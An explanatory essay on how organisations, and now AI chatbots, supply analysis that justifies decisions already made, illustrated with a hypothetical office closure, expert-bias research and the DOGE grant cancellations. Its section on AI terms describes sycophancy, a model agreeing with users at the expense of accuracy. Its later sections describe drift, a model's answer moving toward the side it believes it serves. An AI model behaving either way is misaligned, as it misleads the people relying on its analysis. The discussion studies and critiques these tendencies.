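# AI systems used to justify decisions already made

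## What it means to order an analysis after the decision

Decision-based evidence making, a reversal of "evidence-based decision making", is the practice of gathering facts and analysis to support a decision that someone has already made. The management researchers Peter Tingling and Michael Brydon used the phrase in *Is Decision-Based Evidence Making Necessarily Bad?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, to describe organisations that had slipped into the practice while believing they did the opposite. Long before chatbots existed, companies and ministries got this kind of analysis from consultants, in-house analysts and hired experts. AI systems that write fluent reports on request now supply it too. This raises the questions of whether organisations choose and instruct these systems to get the answer they want, whether training the systems to be honest prevents this, and how an auditor,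 a judge or a board member could tell.

Suppose a manager at an insurance company has decided to close the firm's Leeds office. She has told her boss and drafted the letter ending the lease. The board will expect some analysis, so she pastes the rent and staffing figures into a chatbot and asks for "an assessment of whether to close Leeds". The reply is mixed. Closure would save rent, but the penalty for leaving early would cancel most of the first year's saving, and two large clients deal only with that office. She asks again, this time for an assessment "setting out why closure is the right step", and gets a four-page case for closing. She sends it to the board under the heading "Assessment" and deletes the first reply.

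In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, Boswell (2008) distinguished three ways organisations use research: instrumental, substantiating and legitimising. With small changes to the story, the Leeds office could illustrate each of them. Instrumental use means using an analysis to decide, so that a different result could have changed the decision. The manager would be doing this if the lease penalty could still have kept Leeds open. Substantiating use means using an analysis to support a position one already holds. If the finance director wanted to keep the office and the board was split, four pages of reasons would help her win. Legitimising use means having an analysis to show that the organisation is competent to decide. If nobody objected to the closure but head office liked its managers to be "data-driven", an assessment in the file would serve this purpose even if nobody read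 past the first page.

Governments keep commissioning research and then ignoring it. The usual explanations are that voters want something else, that officials have no time to digest the findings, or that researchers write badly. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, the political scientist Boswell points out that these explain why governments ignore the research but not why they keep paying for it. The spending makes sense if the research also gives credibility to the agency or to a policy it already favours.

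Her theory, which she tried out on the European Commission's migration research, also predicts that organisations will seek substantiating analysis when others contest their position and all sides accept that evidence ought to settle the matter. If the board voted on loyalty to Leeds, the manager would have little reason to order a memo. Boswell allowed that symbolic use can be a habit nobody reflects on, so the manager may order the memo without cynicism, sincerely thinking that one should get an assessment before a board meeting.

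### Would a contrary answer have changed the decision?

That question separates instrumental use from the other two, and it is a better guide than the order of events. Someone can order an analysis months before the formal vote with their mind already made up, or order one the day after choosing and still be willing to reverse the decision.

The contrary answer used in the test has to be one the analysis could realistically have produced, such as a finding that the move loses money for three years, because a memo showing that the closure was illegal would stop almost any manager. The result may also differ between parts of a decision. Perhaps nothing would have kept the office open, but a bad forecast would have delayed the closure or improved the redundancy terms. In that case the analysis was instrumental for the timing or terms and substantiating for the closure itself.

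The test is much harder to apply from outside, because an outsider sees only what happened. A decision that went ahead after a favourable analysis looks the same whether or not an unfavourable one would have stopped it, and the outsider usually sees only the favourable analysis.

Some invented numbers show how much the hiding matters. Say a chatbot returns a favourable memo 80% of the time when closing an office is wise and 30% of the time when it is unwise, and the board starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the manager asks once, having promised to show whatever comes back, a favourable memo should move the board from 50% to about 73% confidence that closure is wise. Now let her ask up to ten times and show only a favourable reply. If the attempts are independent, she will get at least one favourable memo in practically all of the wise closures, and in 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%,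 of the unwise ones. The board should then move from 50% to 51%. The memo could be word for word the same in both cases. (Real attempts are not independent, since one model working from one set of figures will tend to repeat itself. But a manager who rewords the request to name the conclusion she wants may not need ten.)

Boswell proposed some outward signs that do not require reading anybody's mind:

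| Use | What the research covers | Decision-makers' interest in it | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Matters tied to the organisation's performance targets | Intensive; they take up the findings | No obvious interest |
| Legitimising | A looser fit with policy goals | Loose ties to the researchers | Wide, to show that research is going on |
| Substantiating | The points in dispute | Some exchange; they want usable findings and care little about method | Selective, aimed at the people who matter to the dispute |

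The Leeds memo fits the bottom row. The most telling sign in that row is selective publicity, but people can detect it only if they can find what the manager held back. Boswell was cautious about how much such signs can show. She described her own case study as a first "plausibility probe" and noted that the conditions favouring the three uses overlap.

### Honest relatives

Some respectable practices look a lot like this one. For example, the manager could write to the Leeds staff that the office is closing and give her reasons. The staff would know that the decision came first, and nobody would mistake the letter for an independent study.

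If a chatbot drafts the letter from the rent figures alone, it can produce good reasons for closing Leeds without any access to the manager's reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes giving a rationale for a choice from identifying why the person made it, and argues that common evidence about language models supports crediting them only with the first. The letter stays honest if the manager checks that the reasons in it are hers.

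She could also commission an openly one-sided brief. A judge reads a barrister's argument knowing who paid for it, discounts it accordingly, and hears the other side. Or she could check a provisional choice by asking for the strongest case against closure before the lease letter goes out. That analysis comes after the choice but still passes the test, as long as she would hold the letter back if the case persuaded her.

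Each of these becomes misleading through concealment. A brief is misleading if it is headed "Assessment", a letter of explanation is misleading if the manager later presents it as the study that led to the decision, and a check is misleading if she discards a bad result.

Tingling and Brydon hold that evidence gathered after a decision is not always bad, because evidence can make a decision, inform it or merely support it, and supporting evidence has legitimate uses. An experienced manager may be right for reasons she cannot easily write down, and the people who must approve or carry out the closure still need figures they can examine. Assembling those figures can also reveal a mistake while there is time to fix it. The figures can serve these purposes even when everyone knows they were gathered after the decision.

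The main reason for worry, according to the same article, is that subordinates shape evidence to fit what they think their leaders expect. In one of its cases, a large North American financial institution had reviewed its e-mail system twice and recommended keeping its supplier both times. Then the head of a small but profitable division pushed for a switch, to suit a tool that only his division used. An analyst reviewing the question a third time would know which answer was welcome without being told. Tingling put the distinction more bluntly in a newspaper column, *Intuition isn't a Substitute for Evidence-based Decision Making*, asking whether managers use information as a drunk uses a lamppost, "for support rather than illumination".

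### Terms from AI

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to respond usefully to requests. The prompt is the text a person gives the model, here the manager's figures and her request. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company deploying the model places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see them. If the insurer had given its own chatbot a system prompt with the instruction to "support the company's cost programme", the manager might get a favourable memo without hinting that she wanted one.

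A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions a model acts on. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, lists three: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the users. The board in Leeds's case only reads the model's output, so it is not a principal.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who described models giving responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to the word because it suggests a courtier seeking favours. It argues that the term describes a pattern in a model's outputs, and that the cause should be sought in the rewards used in training. Sycophancy accounts for only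 part of the Leeds case. A sycophantic model would have leaned towards closure on the first, neutral request, but on the second the manager explicitly asked for the case for closure, and a model with no sycophancy might well have written it.

Honesty training is meant to make a model say what it has grounds to believe and not mislead, even when the principal would prefer otherwise. Anthropic's written standard rules out false statements and false impressions created by "selective emphasis", and it asks for critical engagement instead of "empty validation". But it applies only to sincere assertions. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, the user and the model both know that the essay is not the model's considered view, so Anthropic does not count it as a lie, though the model may add a caveat. Anthropic's rules on avoiding harm cover whether the model should help with a task that might deceive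 someone else.

OpenAI draws a similar line in its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and this requirement keeps any shift in factual stance "transparent and legible". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update to the Spec that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a request assumes a closure was wise. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully match the Spec.

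Both companies' rules make good sense when only the model and the person typing are involved. In Leeds, however, the board doesn't know that the manager asked for only one side. The instruction that would show this stays in her chat window, and she can delete the caveat before she forwards the memo.

### What changes when a chatbot replaces the consultant

Managers could always hire a consultant and hint at the answer they wanted, but a chatbot is cheaper and faster. A consultant's report might take weeks and need budget approval, so managers saved such reports for decisions that were worth the trouble. A chatbot can write four pages in a minute, so managers can now get a report to justify even a small decision, such as closing a car park.

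The number of private attempts changes more. A client who fires a consultant and hires another pays a second fee, and the first consultant still knows what the first report said. Rejecting a chatbot's reply adds no fee, and nobody else knows what the reply said, so the ten attempts in the example above are realistic with a chatbot but absurd with a consulting firm.

A consultant also signs the report, so the firm's name is on the advice if the Leeds closure goes badly. If a firm endorses everything, its endorsements eventually lose value. This restrains the firm only weakly, but nobody signs a chatbot's memo. The chatbot's developer does have a reputation at stake. Anthropic observes that Claude talks to so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", where a single incident of dishonesty can damage trust in Claude generally. That gives Anthropic a reason to care about Claude's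 honesty across millions of conversations, but it doesn't give anyone a particular reason to vouch for the memo about Leeds.

A client's hint to a consultant over lunch leaves no record, but a chatbot service may keep a log of the whole exchange, including the neutral request, the mixed reply and the second request that named the conclusion. An investigator with that log could come closer to applying the test than someone with only a consultant's report. This depends on whether the log survives and who is allowed to see it.

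### Borrowed authority and cheap reasons

An AI system can help to justify a finished decision through two different mechanisms, and evidence about one says little about the other.

In the first, borrowed authority, the AI's standing makes the decision look sound. The manager tells the board that "the AI assessment supports closure", and the board gives the closure more credit than it would give her opinion. This works only if she discloses the AI's part, and only on people inclined to trust it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people recognise authority when it appears reasoned, authored and answerable. A chatbot's memo looks thoroughly reasoned, but it has no identifiable author and nobody at the board meeting can cross-examine it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and says AI's legitimacy is entirely borrowed from the people and institutions that design, deploy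 and rely on it. If so, the Leeds case is somewhat circular: the board trusts the chatbot partly because firms like its own have adopted it, and then trusts the closure because of the chatbot.

The second mechanism is that AI makes reasons easy to produce, and this doesn't depend on anyone trusting AI. The chatbot supplies arguments, the manager presents them under her own name, and the board weighs them as the product of her experience and two weeks of work. Disclosing the chatbot's role would spoil the effect. The mechanism requires a model that will write a competent case for a conclusion it is given.

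The reasons a model gives may not show how it reached its answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports an experiment on choices about affordable housing. Asking models to give a rationale before answering changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices under study, so the rationales could not simply be a record of how the models would have chosen without the request.

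Reasons produced with little effort can also be reused after the decision they were written for. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's idea that a justification invented after a choice can influence similar choices later, because people remember arguments that worked. The four pages on Leeds did not cause the office there to close, but somebody will probably reuse them when the lease on the Bradford office comes up.

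## Studies of organisations and of experts paid by one side

Organisations ordered analysis for show long before chatbots could write it. Some researchers have studied the practice by interviewing officials and observing meetings, which gives a fair idea of why people wanted the analysis. Others have measured how much an expert's opinion shifts when one side in a dispute picks and pays the expert. Both lines of research are relevant to chatbots, which can replace the expert who knows what the client would like or write a report that nobody will read.

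### More information than anyone uses

Martha Feldman and James March argued in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981) that organisations systematically gather more information than they use, and then ask for more. If information served only to improve decisions, they would buy it only when it was reliable and relevant enough to be worth the price.

Organisations collect more information than they need partly for mundane reasons. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a blog post summarising the article, notes that the people who collect information are often not the people who need it, so they care about volume more than relevance. Firms also collect many figures just for monitoring, and most of these never matter unless something goes wrong. Decision-makers know that many of their choices will look bad in hindsight, so they have a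 reason to look into everything beforehand. Where departments slant their figures to win arguments, each gathers more to answer the others, until persuasion becomes "a contest in (mostly unreliable) information" and a sensible boss discounts all of it.

Feldman and March thought these reasons were incomplete because, in an organisation that prides itself on rational decisions, asking for a report also shows that a person is fit to decide, whatever the report contains. Boswell later based her concept of legitimising use on this idea.

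An unread report is weak evidence that somebody had already made up their mind. The number of reports is also weak evidence, at least when a chatbot writes them. Even a perfectly rational firm will order more assessments when their price falls almost to nothing, so an auditor could conclude very little from finding that a company's output had tripled.

Carol Weiss, who had spent years working with the American government on its use of social research, dealt more directly with decisions already made. Her 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, identified seven meanings of "using research". In what she called the political model, decision-makers have taken a stand "that research is not likely to shake", and they use findings as ammunition. Weiss saw some value in this, because a finding with committed partisans is more likely to affect the outcome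 than one without. She mainly asked that all sides have access to the research. In her tactical model, the findings hardly matter. An agency funds a study to deflect criticism, or it supports many academics, who then defend it when its budget is reviewed.

Chatbots partly meet Weiss's request, because the finance director who wants to keep the Leeds office can have one write her own four-page case. But the manager may still be the only person with the lease and the client list, and a chatbot can't use documents that nobody has given it.

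*When Do Environmental Decision Makers Use Social Science?* (Romsdahl, 2005) gathers 54 references on how governments use research. Five describe research as a way of justifying decisions already reached, and three of those also suggest that officials are especially likely to use information that supports a decision they made on other grounds. Several researchers have therefore observed the practice independently, but the review doesn't show how common it is, because the search was not exhaustive and most of the literature concerns social policy. The review also contains contrary evidence. Decision-makers in mental health told Weiss they were open to controversial research that upset comfortable assumptions. In a later study, people in the same field said they looked for authoritative information to back their judgement when someone might challenge it, and quite possibly the same people did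 both.

### When the problem comes second

Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, argued that an organisation often starts with an action and then finds a problem for it to solve. He drew on earlier work by Hewitt and Hall, who described how a group talks in stock phrases until it agrees on a cure. The group then chooses a core problem that the cure would fix. It builds a theory to connect the two and tests it against past events and made-up examples, so that the action ends up looking like a response to the problem.

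Starbuck's main case was Facit, a Swedish maker of office machines that employed 14,000 people by 1970. Its top managers believed in mechanical calculators. When electronic ones appeared, the managers consulted the company's market information and concluded that customers would switch slowly. But Facit gathered that information from people who bought mechanical calculators, and had no way to hear from people buying electronic ones. Demand for mechanical calculators then collapsed. To save the calculator factories, the managers closed factories that made typewriters and office furniture. After the board sold the company, its new managers discovered that demand for typewriters was at least three times what Facit could produce.

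Nobody at Facit needed to order a dishonest study, because the company's routines already determined whom it asked. A chatbot will not necessarily help with this. If a manager asks for an assessment of "how to fix our cost problem in Leeds", even an honest model may compare ways of cutting costs without checking whether Leeds has a cost problem.

Starbuck claimed that organisations spend a large share of their activity inventing problems to justify their actions, and a very small share solving problems. He had read every transcript of problem-solving talk he could find, but he gave no count to support the claim, and one would expect to find bad habits in his cases of organisations in crisis. His account is most useful as a reminder that people who have already made a decision can choose the question to fit it, as well as the answer.

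### What officials wanted from their own research

Boswell studied the European Commission's motives for using research. Her theory links each use of research to what an organisation needs to survive. An agency judged by its results has reason to use research instrumentally, provided it recognises that it lacks knowledge. One judged by its statements and proposals has more reason to use research to look competent. Either kind may want research to support a position that others contest. Insecurity about its future or budget makes an organisation keener to use research in all three ways.

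The Commission's directorate for justice, liberty and security closely fitted the second description. It proposed immigration policy but had little part in carrying it out, and member states kept questioning whether it should have any role. In 2002 the directorate set up the European Migration Network, officially to supply research that would improve policy. Boswell interviewed nine Commission and national officials, collected questionnaires from ten of the directorate's staff, sat in on three of the Network's meetings and read its documents.

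Boswell found that the directorate had begun with no clear idea of what it wanted to know, but preferred to have independent scholars with good reputations do the research. National interior ministries wanted their own officials instead, and the Commission eventually agreed. One senior official told her that the original hope of an objective view of migration had been "utter nonsense", since one side or the other would use any finding politically. The Network's first big study was so controversial that the Commission cancelled the launch and published it months later, after heavy editing.

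Later studies were narrower, and the Commission timed some of them to feed into its proposals. Others were scheduled too late to do so. A report on asylum reception, for example, came out after the relevant law was in force. Few staff outside the small group running the Network knew that its studies existed, yet the directorate printed glossy brochures and sent them to members of the European Parliament with letters from the Director-General.

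The directorate promoted to outsiders research that its own staff weren't reading. Bad planning doesn't explain that, though it could explain the lateness. Boswell concluded that the Network served mainly to make the directorate look competent, at least at first. She found that those who ran the Network stressed its usefulness to policy, while senior planners were more interested in whether it could support the Commission's preferences. It could do so, for example, by getting governments used to discussing a blocked subject, such as migrants working in health care.

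An insurer that buys a chatbot might be similarly divided over its purpose. The IT department may sincerely believe that managers use it to make decisions, the managers may use it to justify decisions they have already made, and the chief executive may mostly want to mention it in the annual report. If an investigator asks why "the company" ordered an assessment, the answer is therefore likely to depend on who responds.

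### How an estimate becomes a fact

Dorren and Van Dooren (2021), in *Chameleonic knowledge*, studied how a single "ex ante" analysis can serve so many purposes. Ex ante analyses, such as cost–benefit studies and environmental assessments, predict a project's effects before it is built. They followed three transport projects, a Dutch motorway scheme and two port-related projects in Flanders, each with a budget of roughly €500 million or more. Between November 2017 and July 2019 they spent about 200 hours in 74 meetings, some closed to the public.

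The researchers saw almost every use that theorists have described. Some people wanted to use the numbers to settle the matter. Members of one project team wanted to use an analysis to tell "the story of the project", and someone else hoped that thorough studies would reduce the risk of losing in court.

Part of the explanation is that the inputs were negotiable while the results looked exact. Civil servants listed on a flipchart what the analysis should cover, and interest groups added their concerns. Months later a table gave the cost differences between options to the eurocent, although much of the input had come from interviews with transport companies. Dorren and Van Dooren coded whether people spoke of results as certain or as dependent on assumptions. The analysts spoke with certainty in 57% of their statements, and the chairs of public meetings did so in 78%. The same person often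 switched between the two within minutes, treating the analysis as a rough model when it was inconvenient and as proof when it helped.

It was also hard to find anyone responsible. Analysts referred questions to the government manuals that supplied their models, and officials pointed to the analysis. When a member of one project team demanded to know where a forecast had come from, the project manager could only say it came from "under the bonnet".

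People trusted the studies anyway. They liked detail, complexity, and results that did not seem to reflect anybody's preference. The chair of one public meeting reassured the audience that two computers had run a shipping simulation for eight hours a day. The main exception was a study that found none of the options would significantly increase traffic. People who lived or ran businesses nearby had seen the traffic, so they remained unconvinced through eleven months of meetings.

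A chatbot can easily produce much of what earned trust in those meetings. It can add unlimited detail, and its memo appears to come from nobody in particular. The residents' resistance suggests that people with direct experience of the subject are best placed to object. A board that has never visited the Leeds office has no such experience to check the memo against.

Fieldwork of this kind is good at showing why people want an analysis and how they talk about it once they have it, but it can't show how common the behaviour is. Three projects are too few, and Boswell chose her directorate because it was likely to use research symbolically. Numbers have to come from settings where many experts answer comparable questions for clients who want particular answers.

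### Experts with the same file

In an American trial, the prosecution and the defence may each hire a psychologist to assess the same defendant, and their assessments tend to differ in the direction each side would like. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) lists several explanations: the expert may knowingly give the opinion they are paid to give, may unconsciously favour the side that hired them, or may hold fringe views that happen to suit the client.

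For the purposes of AI, the ways an expert comes to favour the paying side can be reduced to two. In selection, the client hires an expert who already agrees. In drift, the expert's opinion moves towards the client's after hiring, whether or not the expert notices. The two are hard to tell apart from court records. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that opposing experts in real cases had given the same offenders scores that favoured their own clients, but lawyers might have picked experts whose attitudes suited them.

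For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) recruited 108 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders in a staged case, supposedly for a real client. They randomly assigned each expert to the prosecution or the defence, so selection could not explain any difference between the groups. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer posed as counsel for one side or the other and gave the experts about fifteen minutes of encouragement suited to that side. All the experts then scored the same three offenders from real, anonymised files, and some scored a fourth. Only four participants guessed the deception.

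The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effect was d = 0.85, meaning the gap between the two averages was 0.85 times the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

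The effect was clearer on a psychopathy checklist that relies on the clinician's judgement than on a more standardised tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. In follow-up surveys, the experts knew such bias existed but often did not see that it might affect them. Romsdahl's review describes something similar at the US Forest Service, where scientists who were trying to be balanced produced findings that favoured logging. Few of the scientists had expected this, though most recognised the pattern afterwards.

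This is strong evidence of drift, but the experiment had no group working for a neutral party, so it can't show how much of the gap came from each side. The experts also heard a talk from "their" lawyer, so the experiment doesn't show that knowing who the client was would have been enough on its own to cause drift.

Later results are more mixed. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 people with training in legal psychology a summary of a child abuse case and told each that they worked for the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. The groups did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the accusation. They did stress different evidence, and those assigned to the defence put more weight on evidence that undermined the accusation. Half of the participants also had to compare competing explanations in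 a structured table, a method that intelligence analysts use to counter bias, but this made no significant difference.

More than half of these participants were still students. The sample was also smaller than Otzipka and Volbert had planned, so they could have missed a modest effect on the ratings. The result is still a useful warning for anyone checking a memo, because an expert can reach the same conclusion as a neutral colleague but give the client a more useful document, and checking only the conclusion would not reveal the difference.

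There is also evidence of selection. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked American forensic psychologists for their views on the death penalty and who they would work for in capital cases, and analysed 206 replies. Most (68%) would work for anyone, and 20% would refuse all such cases. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and this group opposed the death penalty most strongly. Neal had expected some psychologists to work only for the prosecution, but none would. This selection by experts has much the same effect as selection by clients. However, Neal did not check the psychologists' stated preferences against the cases they took.

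A client's selection of experts may well matter more than the experts' drift towards the client. If the largest gap that Murrie and colleagues found came equally from both sides, each group moved about 0.43 of a standard deviation towards its client. Again assuming a bell curve, a client who consulted two independent, unbiased experts and disclosed only the more favourable opinion would gain 0.56 of a standard deviation on average, or 1.16 with five experts.

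### Shopping for auditors and ratings

Companies choose their own auditors, who check the accounts and can alarm lenders by issuing an unfavourable opinion. Regulators have long worried about "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for a more lenient auditor. Earlier research seemed to show that it didn't work, since companies that changed auditor after a bad opinion often got another bad opinion. The accounting researcher Clive Lennox pointed out in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000) that the right comparison is with the opinion the company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditor.

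Lennox used a statistical model of British companies and their auditors to estimate the opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about switching auditors, which nobody can observe. He found that the companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often. On this evidence, companies successfully shop for favourable opinions, and one way they do so is by keeping a lenient auditor. The study covers far more decisions than anyone could observe in meetings, but the records don't contain motives. Lennox had to infer them from the pattern of decisions, and that inference depends on how accurately the model estimated the missing opinions.

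Credit ratings offer a rare chance to compare the two routes. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and bonds into securities called collateralised debt obligations and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined these ratings in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013). If banks were shopping for ratings, securities with two top ratings should have been safer than those with only one, because a bank showing only one may have hidden a worse rating from the other agency.

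Securities with top ratings from both agencies defaulted more often than those with a top rating from only one. The researchers found that when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, an agency tended to raise its rating above what its own model supported. This catering, as they called it, is a form of drift. A second opinion protects against selection, but it gives little protection if both agencies are competing for the same client.

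### Selection and drift in AI models

With AI, selection would mean that a manager tries several models, or several wordings, and keeps the answer she likes. This could happen even if her preference had no influence on any model's answer. If she got a memo this way, rerunning her exact request on the same model should often produce a similar memo, while other models and equally reasonable wordings would tend to produce less favourable ones. Hiding her preference from the models would not prevent selection. Making each model more honest might not help much either, since she could still pick the most convenient of ten honest answers.

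Drift would mean that the model's answer changes when its input reveals what the manager wants or who it is working for. The same facts should then produce a different answer once someone removes the client's name or swaps the sides. If models resemble the forensic experts, their answers should change more on questions of judgement than on arithmetic, and their choice of evidence might change even when the conclusion doesn't. Hiding the preference from the model would help against drift, and honesty training might too.

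Models are much easier to study than human experts in one respect, because a researcher can give a model the same file in two fresh conversations and change only the client. A psychologist who has scored a file for the prosecution can't forget it and score it again for the defence, so Murrie and colleagues had to compare different people. A researcher testing a model can also add a neutral client, which their experiment lacked.

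AI models differ from paid experts in other ways too. An expert may come to favour the client's side because the client pays and might hire the expert again. A model isn't paid, but its developer wants customers, and training that rewards answers people like could have a similar effect. Some psychologists in Neal's survey would turn down a client or a whole class of cases, but if a model declines to write a one-sided memo, the manager can get it by rewording the request.

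The two routes also combine more easily with a model than with an expert. An expert usually has an opinion, or at least an attitude, before the client calls, whereas a model may produce one on the Leeds office only in reply to a particular request. If the manager tries ten wordings, some of which hint at the answer she wants, the model drifts within each reply and she selects among them. Someone who later sees only the chosen reply and its prompt could test it for drift, but would learn nothing about the other nine.

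She gains less when the replies are more alike. The figures for two and five experts assumed independent opinions. If the correlation between opinions were 0.75, the client would gain only half as much. Different models may agree at least that closely on many questions, since developers train them on similar text. Close agreement would make shopping for a favourable answer less rewarding but a shared bias harder to spot. A board that asked a second model to check the memo on Leeds might take its agreement as confirmation when both models had the same bias.

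## Two official records of chatbot output used to support a decision

Judges and parliamentary committees can demand e-mails and question people, so they sometimes learn how a document was written. In 2026 they published detailed accounts of two disputed public decisions that involved chatbot output. One cancelled American humanities grants, and the other barred Israeli football fans from a match in Birmingham.

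### The cancelled grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related subjects. Outside experts, agency staff and an advisory council normally review a proposal before the chairman approves it. The agency rarely cancels a grant. An official with about twenty years there could remember only "a couple" of cancellations, and in those he could describe, the recipient had broken the grant's terms. Over three days in April 2025, more than 1,400 grant-holders received letters cancelling their grants, which were worth over $100 million in total.

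Scholarly societies, an authors' association and several grant-holders sued. In the May 2026 *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge McMahon reconstructed what had happened from e-mails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh ran the process. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up in January 2025 to cut federal spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had experience of government or managing grants. On 12 March, the day they first met the endowment's leaders, Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 grants from the previous president's term, with about $322 million still unpaid that the government could "presumably" claw back. McDonald later testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with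 as clean a slate as possible. Fox had already begun searching the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and had listed the grants he found under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

The endowment's staff had meanwhile done their own review. Presidential orders had told agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". The staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. DOGE received their ratings on 13 March, the day after Cavanaugh sent his list.

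The orders on DEI gave no reason to cancel grants that the staff had marked "not applicable". Fox went back through these grants using ChatGPT because, he testified, he wanted to "isolate" more of them "to terminate". He pasted in each project's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to respond factually in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No". Fox didn't define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never looked at the grant applications.

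This prompt was less slanted than the Leeds manager's second request. It didn't name a conclusion, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer "No". But the words "at all" meant that even a slight connection counted, and the 120-character limit left little room to say that a connection was trivial. One project would have digitised old African-American newspapers from California. An honest model might well say that this relates to diversity in some way, so a prompt like Fox's could produce a long list of grants to cancel even if every answer was accurate.

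Fox's choice of which grants to check also mattered. If a second reviewer checks everything the first one cleared, and every "Yes" counts, the list can only get longer. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 20% of harmless grants, and their mistakes are independent, together they will wrongly flag 36% of them.

Some of the answers were odd. A project called "How the City Became Plastic" examined how plastics companies persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT answered "Yes" with a one-sentence summary and the tag "#DEI", but no explanation of how the project related to DEI. It also answered "Yes" for the repair of a colonial house in Albany, on the ground that this would celebrate Dutch settlers' architecture and culture. A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, got a "Yes" on the ground that the event had affected Black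 civil rights. Fox defended this last answer under oath, saying the film was "focused on a singular race".

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the list to the acting chairman. Nobody told the acting chairman that a chatbot had written them, and he testified that he didn't consider AI a suitable tool for the job. On 1 April he e-mailed Fox that there was "no justification" for cancelling projects whose rationales made clear that they had no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh later testified that he and Fox "both rejected" the acting chairman's recommendation.

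The letters began to go out the same day. DOGE staff had drafted them and typed in the acting chairman's signature. The standard letter said that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that the agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It gave no reason specific to the project, so grant-holders didn't learn from it what ChatGPT had written about their work. The most important reader of ChatGPT's rationales was apparently the acting chairman, whose name DOGE needed on the letters.

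### Would a "No" have saved a grant?

The chatbot's DEI labels almost certainly did not determine the cancellations as a whole. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants "to cancel" and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. McMahon counted 1,057 cancelled grants with a DEI label, so DOGE cancelled roughly 420 without one. If these figures all cover the same set of grants, DOGE cancelled about 91% of the grants that had no DEI label.

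A "Yes" ruled a grant out, since Cavanaugh agreed under oath that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the list of grants to keep. A "No" would therefore have raised the chance of being kept from zero to about 9%, assuming the grant then fared like the others without a label. The Colfax film's chance would probably have been lower than that, because the grants DOGE kept were largely for archives such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

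The acting chairman's e-mail is more direct evidence. In it, he asked DOGE to spare grants whose rationales showed no link to DEI, which suggests that DOGE had seen some unfavourable answers and went ahead anyway. When he explained the e-mail under oath, he said he had worried that some rationales gave too little basis for the label, so he may have been thinking of weak "Yes" answers as well as outright "No" answers. In either case, DOGE went ahead despite the weak reasons.

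Two of the projects, both concerning war veterans, are the opinion's best example of a case where ChatGPT's answer might have decided what happened to a grant. One, a series of discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, got a "Yes" and lost its grant. The other, which brought veterans and residents of West Texas together to discuss books about war, got a "No", and DOGE didn't mark it for cancellation. But Fox and Cavanaugh might have made the same choice without ChatGPT, since Fox was already searching for words that referred to minorities. McMahon used the two projects to show that DOGE had discriminated by race.

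A more charitable reading is that Fox needed a quick way to find the grants that the president's orders covered. He would then have been using ChatGPT instrumentally, as a crude sorting tool. This could explain the 1,057 grants with a label, but not why DOGE also cancelled most of the others.

The judge had less need to settle this. She found that DOGE had cancelled the 1,057 grants because of their perceived connection to DEI "and that basis alone", and also that it had treated grants as suspect because they dated from the Biden administration. Both reasons were unconstitutional, so the lawsuit's outcome didn't depend on whether one would have been enough without the other, though this does matter when testing whether a contrary answer from ChatGPT would have changed the decision. By that test, ChatGPT's answers may have been instrumental for a few grants, but for the great majority they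 supported a decision that DOGE would probably have carried out anyway.

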